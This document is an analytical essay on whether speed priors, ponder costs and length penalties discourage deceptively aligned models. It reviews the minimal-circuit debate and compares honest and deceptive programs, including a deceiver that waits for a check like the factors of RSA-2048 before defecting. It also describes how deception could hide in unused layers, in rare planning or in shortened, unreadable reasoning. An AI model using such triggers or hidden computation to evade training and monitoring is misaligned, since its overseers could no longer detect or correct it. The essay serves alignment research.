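Per-token penalties don't account for the amount of computation in a forward pass. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the original 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 10,300 tokens per AIME problem, and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 16,000. A per-token penalty would favour the larger model, even though it used about 14 times as much computation in total, if computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

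A short search can fit into this unpenalized computation, as planning did in the feed-forward Sokoban network. For example, a language model could evaluate five approaches in parallel and write down only the best one. A model with ordinary layers could not continue such a search for long, but one that repeats its layers, or feeds internal vectors back to itself instead of written tokens, could add serial steps without writing anything.

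### Removed, more selective or unwritten

The token counts and accuracy scores best support the view that moderate penalties make written search more selective. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut far more text from the reasoning on grade-school problems than on competition problems, as the incentives in their formula would suggest.

Tight limits remove useful search as well. With a 4,096-token cut-off, the smaller DeepSeek model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME, so training had not replaced the missing reasoning with equally good heuristics. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, removing the last part of the search also reduces performance the most.

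It is harder to tell how much search has continued without being written. A model's text gets shorter and its accuracy stays the same whether it drops pointless backtracking or learns to do that backtracking within its layers. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to look inside the network before and after the penalty, for example with probes like those of Bush and colleagues.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* provides direct evidence that a length penalty can make reasoning harder to read without removing it. A model had to track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty that conflicted with this task led it to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was reasoning about. The model presumably still tracked the coin, since the task required it.

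Results on more ordinary questions are less worrying. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured how well the written reasoning predicts a model's answers to related questions. Most methods for shortening the reasoning made these predictions worse, but some removed 40% to 65% of the text without this loss. The models also reported the influence of a biasing hint about as often as before, except in some cases of very heavy compression. In a smaller study, *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, reasoning became more faithful on a test with hints, although the models took some shortcuts.

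OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines the practice of reading a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it reached its answer. Shorter reasoning gives readers less to check, and a step missing from it is only weak evidence that the model skipped that step.

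## Speed priors against deceptive models

A deceptively aligned model performs well in training only to protect a different objective from gradient descent, and it stops cooperating once training can no longer affect it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the most dangerous ways a mesa-optimizer could fail. A model that heads for a green arrow instead of the exit of a maze is misaligned but not deceptive, because it has no strategy for getting through training.

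The argument for using a speed penalty against deception is that deception requires reasoning that the task does not. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a survey of the idea, compares a worker who thinks only about the task with one who also thinks about how the boss will judge the work and may end up planning to take the boss's job.

### The smallest circuit

The debate began with boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates without loops. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a goal-directed program that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own ends. He suspected that it could not, because if a circuit reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well.

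This is hard to prove because cryptographic methods could scramble a daemon so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. Christiano also thought the answer would have little direct practical importance, because nearly all realistic training has a strong simplicity prior.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues extended the idea from daemons to learned search in general. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Later that year, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive.

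His argument starts with a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them is a learning algorithm. Each task might be to label a new image, given some labelled examples. For each task, the circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it. Suppose this search finds a deceptive policy on one task.

Now combine the n tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. The expected score of a circuit π on the combined task is the average of its scores on the original ones:

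V*(π) = (V₁(π) + … + V_n(π))/n

The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the set is therefore also the smallest that reaches it on the combined task. This circuit still runs the deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up, so it is deceptive.

The argument works because a fast search doesn't have to produce a fast policy. Minimizing the number of gates makes the search efficient, but the search may choose policies for their simplicity, which could favour deceptive ones. The construction isn't specific to deception, so it applies equally to any other bad property a policy could have. The argument depends on the assumptions that learning is sometimes the way to handle a set of tasks that takes the fewest gates, and that it would produce a deceptive policy on one of those tasks. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty can't be the whole solution to deception, though it might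 be part of one.

### Why the smallest circuit may not be the fastest program

Whether learning is ever the most efficient method depends on whether one minimizes circuit size or a program's running time. A circuit's size includes everything it stores, because every gate operates on every input. A program can store a large table and spend time reading only the entry it needs.

Suppose there are 1,000 classification problems. A ready-made classifier for one problem takes 10,000 gates, and a learning algorithm that can solve any of them takes a million. A circuit containing all the classifiers needs 10 million gates, so the learning algorithm is the smaller circuit. But a program that picks out the right classifier and runs it is faster, because it takes about 10,000 operations while the learning algorithm takes about a million.

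Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, argues that a formal speed prior, which penalizes description length as well as running time, can still favor a learning algorithm over a lookup table. A lookup table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but he expects a learning algorithm's length to grow only logarithmically. He expects the running times of both to eventually grow logarithmically, so the prior would favor the learning algorithm, as the shorter program, once there are enough tasks.

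Compressing the table might change this. One commenter replied that a good enough compressor would itself be a learned algorithm. A program that takes up kilobytes can compute a chess endgame database that takes up petabytes. In another comment on the post, Christiano basically agreed that a table is always faster than learning if a program can choose which parts of its memory to use. He described circuit size as one fairly extreme way of trading description length against speed.

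An ordinary feed-forward network resembles a circuit because it runs all its layers on every input. Adding a halting head makes it a little more like a program because it can skip later steps, but each step still runs the whole repeated block. Results about smallest circuits or fastest programs therefore don't transfer directly to networks with a ponder cost.

Which algorithm is fastest depends on the reference machine. For example, the survey discusses checking whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. For a string of length N, the best method takes time proportional to N log N on a Turing machine with one tape, but only N on a machine with two.

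### An honest program and two deceptive ones

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) considers the two priors together, since neural network training already favours simplicity. The argument assumes that when two programs perform equally well, training usually picks the one the priors favour. It does not cover a model that acquires a bad objective early in training and later becomes aware enough to protect it.

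The post compares three mesa-optimizers. All of them contain a search routine and knowledge of the outside world.

- The honest program stores a routine that identifies a goal matching the training objective, then searches for an action that serves that goal. It may still be misaligned on inputs unlike those in training.
- The slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own. On every input, it works out that it has to pass training to reach the outside world, then works out what training rewards and does that.
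- The fast deceiver stores the honest program's goal routine, its own simple goal and a check for whether it is still in training. The check might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. Trainers can't produce the factors, so they can't trigger the bad behaviour during training.

The costs of each program, leaving out what all three store, are:

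| Program | Description length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | G | r + s |
| Slow deceiver | S + M | D + W + s |
| Fast deceiver | G + S + C | q + r + s |

The lengths are G for the goal routine, S for the simple goal, C for the training check, and M for the code that combines the current environment with the outside world. Searching for an action takes s steps, and the goal routine takes r steps. The slow deceiver takes D steps to rederive the training goal and W steps to combine the environments and plan for the outside world. The fast deceiver's check takes q steps.

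Let p be the price of one step in bits. The slow deceiver loses to the honest program if its extra running time costs more than the description length it saves:

p(D + W − r) > G − S − M

If the other terms are small, this becomes pD > G. In words, storing the goal has to be cheaper than rederiving it. (The post's own inequality appears to have its sign reversed, but its cost terms and conclusion both require this direction.)

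Suppose that storing the goal costs 100 bits and rederiving it takes 50 steps. Suppose also that the fast deceiver's check costs 10 bits and one step, and that the other terms are negligible. Leaving out the shared search, the total costs in bits are:

| Price per step | Honest | Slow deceiver | Fast deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100 | 0 | 110 |
| 1 bit | 100 | 50 | 111 |
| 2 bits | 100 | 100 | 112 |
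| 3 bits | 100 | 150 | 113 |

Without a speed prior, the slow deceiver scores much better than the honest program. It scores worse once the penalty per step exceeds 2 bits. The fast deceiver scores worse than the honest program at every penalty because it contains everything in the honest program plus the check and a second goal.

### The exchange rate between length and time

Nobody knows how heavily ordinary training penalizes each step of computation. The post suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rederiving it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. As partial evidence, it cites the history of chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics have saved as much computation as an exponential increase in hardware would have provided. But the post describes this intuition as vague and calls for others to measure the exchange rate between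 storage and computation, which may be possible with current models.

The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. Under the logarithmic speed prior that Filan, Hutter and Leike analyzed, doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its penalty. If the honest program takes 1,000 steps and the slow deceiver takes 1,050, the extra time adds only 0.07 bits, far less than the 100 bits the deceiver saves. The deceiver would lose only if rederiving the goal made it run about 2^100 times as long as the honest program. The argument therefore works only if the penalty per step is close to fixed, as it is with a ponder cost.

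A weak penalty on running time can even favour learned search in general. Suppose a program of k bits solves a task in T steps, and a short search routine can find it by testing every program of that length, which takes about 2^k · T steps. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, the total for running the program directly, including its length, is k + log₂ T bits. The total for the search is higher by the length of the routine, so the direct program is slightly favoured. If each doubling adds only half a bit, the search saves k/2 bits before counting the routine's length, or 500 bits for a 1,000-bit program. A search faster than brute force could be favoured even at one bit per doubling. If the penalty on running time is too weak, selection would favour models that search internally, as the 2019 paper suggested for a simplicity prior.

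### Disputes about the comparison

In the example, at 2 bits per step, the fast deceiver loses by only 12 bits, which the post acknowledges is slight. That is enough if training always selects the program with the lowest total penalty, but gradient descent makes local changes to a network, so a small disadvantage may have little effect. The check could also require less extra computation if the task already requires the model to recognize what kind of situation it is in, because a deceptive model could use the same computation to decide when to defect.

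More active deception requires more computation. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, another name for this kind of deception, discusses models that already undermine their developers in training, for example by inserting backdoors into code. These models need computation both to carry out the sabotage and to avoid detection, which adds to what the literature calls speed costs. A speed prior would therefore penalize active sabotage more than patient waiting.

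One commenter on the 2022 post objected that it treats search as a routine that can be paired with any goal. A trained model's goals and methods may be too entangled to separate this way. Its heuristics would serve the goal it had learned to pursue, and it might have no heuristics for pursuing a secret goal. The author replied that the programs are only caricatures and that the comparison doesn't require a literal separation, because any mesa-optimizer has some minimum size and a deceptive one needs additional machinery. I find neither side decisive, since entanglement could make deception require more resources while also making the cost formulas meaningless.

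The same commenter described a model that is trained to guard a diamond, learns that its trainers judge it through cameras, and then fools the cameras. The author agreed that the argument does not apply here. The model pursues what training actually rewarded, so it has no second objective for a speed prior to penalize.

Another commenter suggested that rederiving the goal might take almost no extra computation, because a competent optimizer has to understand its environment anyway. If it took 5 steps instead of 50, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 20 bits per step. The author answered that the honest program could then save space in the same way, by storing a short instruction to find out what the environment rewards and do it, while the deceiver would still need a separate goal and the reasoning that connects the two. The commenter countered that a simple goal such as "maximize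 knowledge" may be shorter than any instruction to serve other people's goals. This dispute matters more to the argument than the exact size of the penalty, because it determines whether the honest program has to store anything that takes many bits.

Memory also reduces the computation that deception requires. If the slow deceiver can rederive the goal once and reuse the result over 100 episodes, the 50 steps average out to half a step per episode, and the required penalty rises from 2 bits per step to 200. The post concludes that a speed prior may not be effective on a model with memory across episodes, and recommends avoiding such memory.

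### The cost of a strong speed prior

A commenter argued that a pure speed prior would produce a lookup table of the training data, which would not generalize at all. The author agreed about a pure speed prior but not about a moderate one. Good heuristics for Go are a step towards a lookup table, and under a limited time budget they beat a search without heuristics.

Hubinger's objection, which the post quotes, is based on double descent. As networks grow, their errors on new data often fall, rise around the size at which the network can only just fit its training data, and then fall again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near this peak in errors. The survey replies that depth may be a better measure of speed than size, since networks of different depths can perform equally well. This reply is reasonable, but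 a penalty on depth does not penalize parallel computation.

According to *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarizes a later argument by Hubinger, deceptive models are indeed slower and use more computation than aligned ones, but a bias towards less computation is still an unlikely solution because the resulting models would not perform competitively.

### Searches that ignore the penalty

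Carauleanu suggests one way a speed penalty might still work despite Hubinger's argument about learning algorithms. If the loss penalizes the model's total running time, that total includes the time taken by any policy that an inner search finds and runs. The loss would then push gradient descent towards inner searches that find fast policies.

A speed penalty may favour honest policies only very weakly. Suppose an inner search takes a million steps and then runs either an honest policy for 100 steps or a deceptive one for 150. The 50-step difference is about 0.005% of the total. If finding the honest policy takes even 51 more steps of search, the penalty favours the deceptive one.

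A fast search over programs must itself look for fast programs, which the survey calls the forwarding problem. It describes James Lucassen's attempt to study the problem with a search that runs many programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and gradually adds new ones. The results changed too abruptly with the settings to give much insight. The survey itself proposes estimating and penalizing only the final policy's running time, by training copies of the model to stop just before they reach that policy. It notes that a deceptive model could create a false stopping point, and the extra training would take a lot of compute.

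### Average and maximum time

Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, distinguishes a prior on the maximum computation available for any input from a prior on the average computation used. His argument covers "misbehaviour", meaning any computation, including deceptive planning, that does not improve measured performance.

Suppose nine out of ten tasks need 2 steps and the tenth needs 10. A limit of 10 steps leaves 8 spare steps on each easy task. A deceptive model could use 3 of them for planning without exceeding the limit, but its average would rise from 2.8 steps to 5.5. A penalty on the average would therefore discourage planning that the limit allows.

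"The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive" proposes limiting the number of steps a model can take during training. Developers would start with a low limit and raise it slightly whenever the model could not perform well enough. The honest program should succeed first, since both deceptive programs have to do its work in addition to their own.

This depends on raising the limit in small increments. If the honest program needs 230 steps and the slow deceiver needs 280, raising the limit by 25 steps at a time would reach 250, where only the honest program fits. Raising it by 100 at a time would reach 300, where both fit and the simplicity prior favours the deceiver. According to the survey, such a method would also take a lot of computation, and it isn't clear when performance is good enough to stop. Even with small increments, a limit high enough for the hardest tasks leaves spare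 time on the easy ones.

Colognese suggests penalizing the average number of steps, either directly or by training a second model to predict how many steps each task needs. He compares the prediction approach to PonderNet. He also suggests early exits, though an exit loss normally rewards good early answers without penalizing the use of later layers. He warns that a deceptive model could spoil its early answers to get more time.

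He proposes testing models on new kinds of input to screen out lookup tables. A commenter doubted this would work, because the selected models might be the same tables with just enough extra entries to pass the tests. Tests for deception would help the speed prior more directly, since a deceptive model would need more computation to evade them.

### Can a ponder cost set the price?

"The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive" says that ordinary gradients could not train how long a network runs. A reader linked to Graves's ACT paper in reply. The author answered that ACT might not enforce a speed prior, because later steps could enlarge their outputs to make up for their low weights. When the reader asked whether shared weights would make this difficult, the author suggested that the network could count its steps. Another reader pointed to PonderNet.

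Graves's networks had already behaved as the author described, but only when the penalty was on expected steps. ACT's ponder cost and PonderNet's per-step loss both close that loophole, so the author's objection does not rule out a ponder cost.

A ponder cost might also be large enough. It can be compared with description length by treating training as data compression, where the quantity to minimize is the length of the model plus its loss on every training example, in bits. The model's description counts once, but the penalty for a step counts on every example. With a time penalty of 0.001 nats and a million examples, an extra step on each example adds about 1,440 bits, far above the 2 bits in the earlier example. The looped language models of 2026 had penalties of 0.003 nats or more. Gradient descent doesn't directly minimize this total, so the calculation shows only that a small penalty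 per example need not be too weak.

The larger difficulty is that a ponder cost penalizes whole steps. Suppose each step of a looped model runs a block of eight layers, and the honest program needs 20 layers of serial computation. It has to run three steps, or 24 layers, which leaves four unused. A deceptive model could use two of those layers to check whether it is in training, without adding to the ponder cost. Even with no unused layers, the check could run in parallel with the task if the layers have spare width.

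Rederiving the goal would be harder to do without adding steps. If it takes another 50 layers in sequence, the slow deceiver needs 70 layers and therefore nine steps instead of three. A ponder cost could discourage the slow deceiver without affecting the fast one, which was already the closer competitor in the example at 3 bits per step.

Averaging over training inputs also weakens the penalty on rare deceptive planning. A model that spent six extra steps on such planning for one input in a thousand would raise its average step count by only 0.006. At a penalty of 0.03 nats per step, this adds 0.00018 nats to the average loss. Planning that starts only after the check detects deployment adds nothing to the training loss, because it never runs in training.

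Closing these gaps would require penalizing the computation inside each step. Colognese suggests that better interpretability tools might eventually measure how much computation a network uses on a task, so that training could penalize that computation directly.
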